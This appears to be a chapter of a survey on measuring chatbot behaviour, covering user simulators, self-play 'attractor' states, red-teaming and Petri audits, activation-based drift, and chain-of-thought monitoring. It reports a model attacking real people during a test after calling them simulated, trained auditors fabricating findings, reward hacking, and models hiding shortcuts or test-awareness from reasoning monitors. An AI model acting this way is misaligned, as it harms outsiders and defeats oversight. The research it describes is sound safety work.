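In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing measures of simulator quality detect faults. They broke a simulator in ten ways, such as changing its goal or telling it to approve faulty work, and checked whether its scores fell. Measures adapted from *SimulatorArena* detected six of the ten faults. The index from the τ-bench study, which was by a different team, detected none. All four sets of measures they tried failed to detect a simulator that favoured one agent, even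 though this bias changed the agents' ranking.

One fault cut the simulator's conversations short, which made it look more realistic because the working version talked for longer than real users did. The team's own measures caught all ten faults, but this was partly to be expected because the team designed them in response to the gaps it had found. When the team applied the measures to six simulators, none was best at both ranking agents and resembling users.

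### What simulation is good for

Simulated users are good for finding failures. If a model gives dangerous advice to a simulated patient, the failure is real even if the patient is a little more polite than real patients are. Automated auditors such as Petri have a model play the user for this purpose. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because real users may cause kinds of trouble that the simulator never does.

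Simulation can also rank models that differ a lot, but the ranking may be wrong if some models cope with difficult users better than others. Suppose model A completes 80% of tasks whether or not the user gives all the details at the start, while model B completes 90% when they do and 50% when they don't. If real users give all the details at the start 40% of the time, B completes 66% of tasks and A is better. If simulated users give them 90% of the time, B completes 86% and appears better than A.

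The same problem affects experiments that change one factor. If researchers test a new system prompt that makes the model ask more questions, simulated users who have already explained everything will make the prompt look useless.

Simulations give much less reliable estimates of rates. A simulation can't show what share of real conversations will contain flattery, because that depends on what people ask, how they react and when they leave. It also can't show how a model's habit affects users. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds.

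The tested model may also detect that its user is simulated. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which Claude models had to distinguish real programmers' messages from imitations. More capable models did this better, and the ability to detect imitations was improving faster than the ability to write them. The models could compare real and imitated messages, which is easier than detecting a simulated user unprompted during a conversation, but simulated users could still make a test easier to recognise.

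### Self-play and "spiritual bliss"

In self-play, two copies of a model talk to each other, and neither has to imitate a person. Each copy typically receives the other's replies as user messages. Because no human takes part in the conversation, any recurring topic or habit must come from the model, the opening instruction or the self-play setup.

In the best-known example, Anthropic reported in May 2025 that copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other often drifted into what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In mathematics, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many different starting points. One of the Anthropic researchers interviewed in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* recalled that the conversations turned to consciousness almost immediately, then to spirals of gratitude, and finally to something like bliss.

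Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argued that a small bias could grow as copies of a model responded to each other. For example, if every reply were 10% more effusive than the message before it, the bias would be hard to notice in a single reply, but the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening message.

Anthropic later had each of several models talk to itself in 200 conversations of 30 turns, using variations on an instruction that it could act freely. Blissful endings, with infinity symbols and affirmations in capital letters, occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations but in none by models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Newer models got stuck in other ways. Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations by trading single emoji, and Mythos Preview ended 55% in a coherent but circular discussion of why it couldn't finish.

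The change between versions suggests that training influences these endings. Anthropic left open whether the endings reflect personalities in any meaningful sense or just trained habits of style. It also noticed that the models lacked direction without an outside goal. Some invented a task to do together but dropped it within a few turns.

Some repetition doesn't require a model trained as an assistant. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as chatbots. They ran 50 conversations, each with a different opening sentence and no other instructions, and 35 fell into a repetitive loop within 25 turns. The models were fairly small and old, and each received only the other's latest output, so little kept them on a subject. Still, a loop in self-play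 isn't by itself evidence of a chatbot's personality.

### Where debates end up

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied debates on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. One participant supported a proposal and the other opposed it, usually for 20 turns. They ran debates between copies of the same model and between different models.

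They converted each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that what remained would reflect the model more than the subject. The last replies were the endpoints. Ko and Geiping then measured how far each model's self-play endpoints were from those of its nearest rival:

separation = average squared distance to the rival's endpoints / average squared distance to the model's own centre

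For example, if a model's two endpoints are at 0 and 2 on a line, their centre is 1 and each is a distance of 1 from it, so the denominator is 1. If the rival's endpoints are at 4 and 6, the four squared distances between the two sets are 16, 36, 4 and 16, which average 18. Dividing by the denominator gives a separation of 18.

Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as evidence of separate regions, and every model scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the formula can't give a score below 1, and even identical sets can score above it. If a model and its rival both have endpoints at 0 and 2, the squared distances are 0, 4, 4 and 0, and the score is 2. A score above 1 is therefore no evidence of separation. Four of the eight models, including Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below 2. This doesn't prove that their regions overlap, because a widely scattered model can score below 2 when its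 rival's endpoints are tightly grouped.

Other results give weaker support for the claim. On a two-dimensional map, the models' debates started close together and moved towards different areas. When the researchers grouped the endpoints by model, a standard measure of clustering, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.066. This clustering is stronger than chance would produce but very weak. A clearer test would measure how accurately a classifier could identify the model from its last reply.

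The word "attractor" also suggests that debates on different topics should become more alike. For three of the eight models, the endpoints of these debates were closer together than the first replies, but for the other five they were further apart. Ko and Geiping therefore describe debates as ending in broad regions rather than at a single point.

### Unequal influence

When different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than the endpoints they reached in self-play. Ko and Geiping measured each model's "pull" as the fraction of the way it moved from its own self-play endpoint towards its partner's. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, averaging 0.665, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, averaging 0.266.

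Random variation can also look like pull. Suppose a model's debates usually end at (0, 0) on a map, but its self-play debate happens to end at (0, 3), and its partner's self-play debate ends at (4, 0). If the mixed debate leaves the model at (0, 0), the formula gives a pull of 9/25, or 0.36, although the partner had no effect. Comparing two self-play runs on the same topic would show how much of the measured pull comes from random variation.

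A judge found that Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more when debating Haiku than when debating themselves. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite had a similar effect on flattery. These results are easier to interpret than the distances and are better evidence of influence, because they show which habit increased.

The debates also became friendlier, with agreement on the judge's scale rising from 0.279 in the first few turns to 0.688 in the last few and rebuttals becoming less common. The models were instructed to take opposite sides, so in this setting the pressure to agree seems to have been stronger than the assigned roles. However, stances did not always move together, and Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive throughout.

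### A model's own tendencies or an artefact?

As a control, Ko and Geiping gave both copies the neutral role of "discussant". The conversations still moved towards different regions for different models, so the debating roles can't be the whole explanation. Selected debates also ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds. A second embedding model gave broadly similar results, which makes it less likely that the first one created the pattern.

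None of these controls included a person. Human users bring new information, get bored and change the subject, any of which could stop a habit before it builds up. Messages from another copy of the model may instead reinforce the habit, because they are already in the style that the model tends to continue. Self-play could therefore exaggerate a tendency that is barely noticeable in ordinary use.

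The tendency may still be real. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out for talking about the conversation itself in both Anthropic's free conversations and Ko and Geiping's debates, which used different instructions. In Anthropic's experiment, the conversation itself was the main topic in half of Haiku 4.5's conversations. An artefact of one set-up would be unlikely to appear in the other, although both lacked a human user.

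Long conversations with people can also contain self-reinforcement, as Mehta and colleagues found in the logs of delusional users. Other researchers have measured drift in models' internal activations during long chats. But neither result shows that a particular ending seen in self-play, such as trading emoji, would occur with a person.

A useful experiment would start with two copies of a model and replace one with a person at turn 10. If the habit continued while the person tried to discuss something else, it would be more than an effect of two copies echoing each other. If it disappeared, self-play would still help predict how groups of AI agents behave without supervision, but it would be much less informative about how the model treats its users.

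## Red-teaming and automated audits

The simulated users in most of these studies imitate ordinary people, whereas a red-teamer tries to make the system fail. Red-teaming therefore shows whether a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

Testers often make failure easier on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, about a cyber test that went wrong in July 2026, describes testing models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. This makes sense when the aim is to learn the worst a model can do, but it gives no reason to expect the model to behave the same way as often with users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing separately from fixed tests and from monitoring during training and deployment.

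### Why an attack success rate is not a prevalence

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 times to get dangerous advice from a chatbot and succeeds 200 times, a rate of 20%. The chatbot has 10 million conversations a day. In 1,000 of them a user tries to get the same advice, but these users are less skilled than the red team and only 5% succeed. In the other conversations nobody tries, but the chatbot gives the advice by accident about once in every 50,000:

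| | Conversations | Failure rate | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tries to cause the failure | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| User does not try | 9,999,000 | 0.002% | about 200 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 0.0025% | about 250 |

The red team's 20% success rate is 8,000 times the prevalence, which is 0.0025% of conversations. Attacks are also the smaller source of failures, so if the developer made every attack half as effective, the daily count would fall only from 250 to 225. A researcher can't calculate the prevalence from the success rate without knowing how often users try, how skilled they are and how often the chatbot fails unprovoked, and red-teaming data include none of this.

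The success rate also depends on the test setup. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing multi-turn attacks, can hold the number of turns, the number of retries and the scoring criteria fixed. In its experiments, measured success changed substantially with the judge, because judges differ on what counts as failure, partial progress or success. Two published success rates for the same model may therefore not be comparable.

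It is also harder to interpret a red-teaming exercise that finds no cases of a behaviour. A random sample with no cases limits how common the behaviour can be in ordinary traffic. Even 100,000 failed attacks set no such limit, and a kind of attack that nobody tried might still succeed.

### Attacks over one turn and over several

Attacks that continue over several turns generally succeed more often than single messages. *FERRET* (2026), a study of automated red-teaming, had people label 1,000 attempts. The success rate was 27.4% overall but 6% on the single-turn examples.

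It would be easy to conclude that a model's resistance weakens as a conversation goes on. But a longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances. Five independent attempts with a 6% chance each would succeed at least once about 27% of the time (1 − 0.94⁵), so a gap of this size could appear even if the model were equally resistant at every turn. A better measure is the failure rate among conversations that have not failed yet:

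failure rate at turn t = first failures at turn t / conversations with no failure before turn t

If a model fails in 60 of 1,000 conversations at the first turn and in 56 of the remaining 940 at the second, the failure rate is about 6% at both turns, and the second turn has only given the attacker another chance. A rising rate would be better evidence that the model's resistance weakens during a conversation, although the rate could also rise because the attacker learns from each reply.

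*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, breaks its results down by type of attack, and they vary widely. In one category, the model made unpermitted transfers in 1 of 2,184 single-turn cases and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn cases, roughly a hundredfold increase. In another, the count rose from 5 of 18,885 to 13 of 17,666, which could be chance. The hundredfold increase came from one technique in one cluster of sessions, and the researchers do not draw a general conclusion about multi-turn attacks from it. They recommend reporting results by technique instead of as a single ratio.

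The measured advantage of multi-turn attacks depends on the mix of attack types in the test. Suppose a test has ten types of attack with 1,000 attempts each, and every type succeeds 0.1% of the time in a single turn. Over several turns, nine types stay at 0.1% and one rises to 5%. The overall success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.59%, so multi-turn attacks appear about six times as effective. If half of the attempts had used the type that improved, the increase for the same model would have been about 25-fold.

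Some successes in a multi-turn test take only one turn. At one level of *APort Vault*, the prompt tells the model to call the tool, and 51.6% of the 3,408 multi-turn outcomes were transfers made in the first turn.

### How Petri works

Writing and running multi-turn tests by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have models do it. Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source tool for this, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model runs a conversation with the model being tested, called the target, and a judge model scores the transcript.

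Each audit starts from a seed, a short instruction describing what to test. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's documentation, lists more than 170 built-in seeds. One, a single paragraph long, concerns sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses it to invent the user, write the target's system prompt and hold a conversation of up to 30 turns. It can also make up the results of any tools the target calls. When the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

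The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, and cites the messages behind each score. A high score is bad on most dimensions but good on a few, such as admirable behaviour.

Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool would be independent of any AI company. The current major version is Petri 3, and Meridian Labs had reached release 3.0.9 by May 2026. Petri 3 separates the auditor from the target, so researchers can change one without the other. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in real use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that giving the auditor such material raised one measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%.

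Petri is well suited to exploring many kinds of misbehaviour quickly, but its results don't measure how often a target model misbehaves, even within its own scenarios. One reason is that the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. A target that seldom misbehaves may still do so if the auditor retries often enough. Researchers who want a fairer estimate can switch this feature off. The donated ChatGPT logs have a similar problem in cases where users regenerated a reply until they got one they liked.

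The LessWrong post *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that, by default, the auditor invents different user replies, data and even software for the target in each run. The same seed therefore produces different conversations, even across two runs of the same model, which makes it hard to tell whether changing one detail of a scenario caused a different result. Replays avoid this problem because the models being compared receive the same prefix. Meridian Labs recommends Petri Bloom for measuring a single behaviour reproducibly. It generates a set of tests for that behaviour and runs them with Petri's auditor.

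### When the auditor is at fault

An alarming transcript can also result from the auditor's own behaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to audit better by rewarding successful investigations. They first tried rewarding it for transcripts that scored as concerning on a measure derived from Petri, and then for investigating targets with a behaviour planted in their system prompts. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

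Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. They also had to include targets with nothing planted in them, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With both changes, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6.

The researchers in this experiment knew the right answer because the behaviours were planted. An audit of a real product has no known answer, so someone has to read the transcript to decide whether the target misbehaved or the auditor led it into something that only looks bad. An audit that finds nothing isn't conclusive either. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, an earlier test in which auditing systems like those developers use largely failed on models that had been hardened against them.

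### Petri and WildChat rank models alike

In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll compared Petri's scores with results from a much more ordinary test. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged, without a codebook, whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in Petri results that Jan Leike had published in January.

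The two rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973. The usual formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × D / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.973 means that D is 6. Sheahan and Carroll also report that 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. If there were no ties, both figures together imply that one model moved two places, the two models it passed each moved one place the other way, and the other eight kept the same rank.

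This is surprising because the tests have so little in common. Petri's scenarios are artificial, can last 30 turns and target serious misbehaviour such as deception and undermining oversight. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had one or two user turns, and 3% were only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and are unsure which is right. A model that handles everyday requests well may also tend to behave well when the stakes are high, so ordinary chats would provide evidence about its safety more broadly. Alternatively, Petri's total may mostly reflect common faults that both tests would detect, such as making things up, following instructions poorly or complying too readily.

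An overall score can hide a rare but severe fault. Suppose it is the average of ten scores, nine for common faults and one for a rare, severe fault, and lower is better. Model A gets 2 on each common fault and 6 on the severe one, for an average of 2.4. Model B gets 3 on each common fault and 1 on the severe one, for an average of 2.8. Model A ranks higher although it does far worse on the severe fault. Comparing the WildChat ranking with each of Petri's dimensions separately would help show whether this is happening.

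The common-faults explanation seems somewhat more likely, because it doesn't require short everyday chats to predict behaviour in situations they never contain. General progress could also explain some of the agreement. If newer models do better on both tests, the rankings will match even if neither test can distinguish between two models of the same age. Sheahan and Carroll also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it could share the bias.

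Whichever explanation is right, Petri's total score adds little information about long conversations. If 30-turn audits rank models almost exactly as short chats do, anything the extra turns reveal must be in the individual scores and transcripts.

### What a model answers and what it does

A model's answers to direct questions can be a poor guide to how it behaves during a task. In AISI's July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on people unconnected to the test. During the task, the model had described its targets as simulated. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

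*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. The researchers took the summary of work so far that served as the model's memory of the task and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it directly about the target and the limits of the task.

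After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample even with all 16 additions. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all versions of Claude.

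One possible reason is that a question about harm makes a model consider harm, while a difficult task may not. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, hard tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to confirm this. All of their evidence comes from simulated cybersecurity tasks, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere. Still, if Mythos 5 had been asked in a single-turn benchmark whether such an attack was acceptable, its answer would have been a badly misleading guide to what it did.

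### Rare failures and slow ones

Red-teaming is much better than logs at finding rare and severe failures. A very rare fault will probably not appear in a sample of logs, but a tester who suspects it can set up the right situation and may find it in an afternoon. The conduct in AISI's test appeared when an agent had internet access, a hard hacking task and some of its filters turned off, a combination found in hardly any chatbot conversations. Testers can also try such combinations before release, when there are no deployment logs to search.

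Once testers have found a failure, a developer can add it to the codebook and have a judge look for it in real traffic. This shows how common the failure is in use, which the attack success rate does not measure, though the usual problems of counting rare behaviour still apply.

Red-teaming is weaker at finding harm to people who mean well. An attacker knows what failure to aim for, but the people GPT-4o flattered in April 2025 were not trying to make it do anything wrong. Petri can find some of these harms because its auditor can play a vulnerable user as well as an attacker, though imitating users realistically is difficult. Someone also has to think of the scenario, and a library of seeds about deception and sabotage would probably not lead anyone to ChatGPT's eight opt-in questions, which OpenAI found by looking for annoyed users.

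The largest gap in automated audits is that they miss slow change. Petri's default limit of 30 turns is about 60 messages, while the longest conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs had thousands. Researchers can raise the limit, but a longer audit would still miss changes in the person, because an auditor playing a lonely user can write that it has stopped seeing its friends without any real person becoming more isolated.

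## Reading the model's internal activity during a conversation

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them. Researchers can use these recordings to follow the model through a conversation, without relying only on a judge's reading of the words.

Researchers treat each list of numbers as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Some features of a reply, such as flattery or refusal, seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space. The further a point lies in one of these directions, the more of that feature the reply tends to have.

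Take a toy model with only two numbers per activation. Its ordinary replies average (4, 2), and its replies while playing a character average (1, −2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4), an arrow from role-play to ordinary behaviour. Dividing by the arrow's length, which is 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A reply's projection is its position along that direction:

projection of (x, y) = 0.6x + 0.8y

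Ordinary replies average 4.0 on this scale and role-play averages −1.0. If the replies in one conversation move from (4, 2) to (2, −1), the projection falls from 4.0 to 0.4, nearly three-quarters of the way to role-play. Because the projection measures only one difference between replies, a reply at (6, −4) also has a projection of 0.4, although it is far from (2, −1).

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this subtraction to the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost. The model answered the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts per character, giving 1,200 replies per character. A judge rated how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from replies rated fully in character. They also collected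 default replies to the same questions, using a neutral system prompt or none. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default replies minus the average for the fully in-character replies.

The team also found the direction along which the characters differed most, without using the default replies. In all three models, this direction ran from roles such as reviewer and consultant to figures such as bards and tricksters, with the default assistant almost at the consultant end. It was fairly close to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 (1 would mean the same direction) at the middle layer. So the axis is not just a product of the subtraction, though a different list of characters might have given a different result.

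To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the activations along it while the models wrote. When they pushed away from the assistant end, the models took on characters more fully. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. This resembles the blissful endings of Claude's self-play, but the study did not include Claude. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that assign them a character to get around their safeguards (a type of jailbreak).

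### Drift in simulated conversations

Lu and colleagues then had another model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user personas and generated 20 topics per persona, for a total of 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran the whole set with three models as the simulated user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) so that the quirks of one simulator would not determine the result.

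In coding and writing conversations, the projection fell slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it moved much further towards the other end of the axis. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users. Each point on the published curves averages only the conversations that lasted that long, so survivorship bias could affect the shape of the curves.

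The researchers call this movement "persona drift", though it is a change in activations that may not change behaviour. To see how the two are related, they wrote 2,750 opening turns, each with an assigned character and a harmless question, and followed each with 440 different harmful requests. The projection of the first reply correlated moderately with how often the model then gave a harmful answer (0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model), so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation (the correlation squared). Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended a good deal on the character. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

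That experiment assigned the characters from the start. The evidence that gradual drift leads to harm comes from a few case studies in which a person or a model played a user likely to cause trouble. In one, the user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first, but its projection fell as the user persisted, and it later told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real".

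### What predicted the drift

The researchers converted each user message into an embedding and tested how well the embedding predicted the model's next position on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near the assistant end. The model moved away from that end when users described their own distress, pressed it to reflect on itself or describe its experiences, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

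Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its earlier position. If so, the model drifts because the conversation moves to subjects that draw it away from its usual character, not because it steadily loses that character, and a practical question should bring it back. In one case study consistent with this, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered several unethical requests, but its projection returned to the usual range after a run of ordinary how-to questions. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

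The regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools the four kinds of conversation. Suppose every coding reply has a projection of 4 and every therapy reply a projection of 1, whatever the user's latest message says. An embedding of that message that distinguishes coding from therapy would predict the projection perfectly, even if the earlier conversation had caused the whole difference. Within each conversation, the projection would not change between replies, so the regression would have no change to explain.

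A better test would keep the latest message the same and vary the earlier turns. In Li and colleagues' edited-history experiment, edits that affected the outcome also changed an open model's internal state, but the changes differed between tasks.

### Holding the activations in range

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift with "activation capping", which sets a minimum for the projection. If the projection is already above the minimum, nothing changes. Otherwise:

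new activation = old activation + (minimum − projection) × direction

In the toy model, suppose the minimum is 4.0 and the reply is at (2, −1), so its projection onto the axis is 0.4. The correction adds 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which moves the reply to (4.16, 1.88) and raises its projection to 4.0. The component at right angles to the axis doesn't change.

The team set the minimum close to the average for default replies, so capping probably alters many ordinary replies slightly as well as those that have drifted. They capped activity in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the character-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The team chose the best of many settings using the same tests, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new tests.

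The 60% figure also covers only jailbreaks. To test gradual drift, the researchers replayed the case studies with the same user messages and capping switched on. Qwen's replies no longer endorsed the user's delusion. Llama's original replies had encouraged a user who wanted to leave the world behind, but its new ones identified the messages as signs of serious distress. These results suggest that position on the axis helps cause the behaviour, which the correlations alone could not show. As in other replays, though, the user could not react to the new replies.

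### From open models to deployed systems

It isn't clear how much of this applies to ChatGPT or Claude. The three models have between 27 and 70 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model. None reasoned before answering, since the team switched off Qwen's thinking mode. In the drift experiment they had no system prompt. Deployed systems have one, often along with memory and filters, and any of these could strengthen or weaken the drift. The conversations were also far shorter than the longest ones in Moore and colleagues' logs of delusional users. GPT-4o, the main model in those logs, is closed, so outside researchers can't check whether it drifted along a similar axis.

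### What activations add to a transcript

A transcript can show that a model became more indulgent by turn 12. Researchers can use the model's activations to form a hypothesis about what changed inside it, then test that hypothesis with an intervention such as capping. Activations might also provide a warning before the behaviour changes, which would be more valuable for monitoring.

The experiment with assigned characters gives some support for reading activations, because the first reply's projection predicted later harm even though that reply answered a harmless question. However, the character was visible in the system prompt, so a judge reading the text might have made the same prediction. The user's latest message alone explained more than half of the variation in position, which also suggests that much of the signal is in the transcript. To show that reading activations is worth the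 effort, researchers would need to compare a good text-only judge with one that also receives the projection.

A monitor can also use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect the signal in real time. A probe can show that activations differ when a model cheats, but this alone doesn't establish the title's claim that models know they are cheating, because the difference might reflect something that usually accompanies cheating, such as an unusually hard task.

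The name "Assistant Axis" has a similar problem. Lu and colleagues also pushed base models towards the "assistant" end of the axis, which made them more likely to describe the work of a therapist or consultant and less likely to describe a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to include something like the helpfulness of human professionals, which the models learned before any chatbot training.

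This method also misses a lot. The main directions that separate the characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the replies, but it could easily include habits such as asking the same opt-in question eight times. Activations also come only from the model. They may contain its estimate of the user's mood, but researchers can't use them to check whether that estimate was right or to find out what the user did afterwards.

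### Translating activations into text

A projection measures only what researchers chose in advance to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One copy of a model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

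Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. OpenAI's searches of the written reasoning in its replays would miss such cases.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. Because both halves start as copies of the same model, they could in principle end up using wording that the second half decodes well but a person misunderstands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. Anyone using such descriptions to label transcripts would also need to check them, much as they would validate a judge.

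*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this work at Anthropic as of December 3, 2026. The team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but over the previous year it shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models may write down less of their thinking as they improve, so people who read only what they write may miss more problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations. The team also investigates why models misbehave, for example in cyberattacks on real people and systems.

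Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Some researchers are still optimistic that models can be fully explained. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable, and that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. If this is right, researchers could study a model's own neurons without first training a second model to untangle them. They would still have to work out which neurons matter to a habit that develops over 50 turns.

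### Written reasoning as a third source

A judge can read a model's written reasoning without the special tools needed to study its activations, and may find a motive or suspicion that the reply leaves out. But the model writes this reasoning too, and may omit things that influenced the answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

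Training can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while terms for such shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that did not apply the penalty to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

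For a judge that reads reasoning, the result is worse than a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start, and the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A judge that caught every mention and nothing else would report a 10% fall while the true number rose by 26%. Counting the relevant terms would make the model seem to have improved even more. Because recall fell from 89% to 64%, applying the standard correction for a judge's errors with the recall measured at the start would give a final count of about 90 instead of 126. Researchers who compare model versions this way need to measure recall again for each version, using evidence outside the reasoning, such as the files the model changed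 or the tools it called.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Not penalising the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it is candid, though. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody had noticed because the benchmark for this did not exist when the model came out.

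How far to trust the reasoning also depends on the behaviour. In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot gave hints to 11 models and checked whether they used them without saying so. The models often did this with simple hints, but hardly more often than the baseline rate when using the hint required computation. A model that has to work something out is more likely to leave a trace in its text. Dhoot also found that how often a model follows hints doesn't predict how often it conceals them, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

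Many habits that develop over a conversation are more like the simple hints, because a model can flatter someone or repeat an offer without intermediate steps. Reasoning that never mentions the user's feelings is therefore weak evidence that those feelings didn't influence the reply. For these habits, a judge should probably label the replies and use the reasoning only as supporting evidence.

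## Following the same people over weeks

Researchers have to question the same people several times to find out whether chatbot users have stopped asking friends for advice. To show that the chatbot caused the change, they also need a comparison group that used a different chatbot or none.

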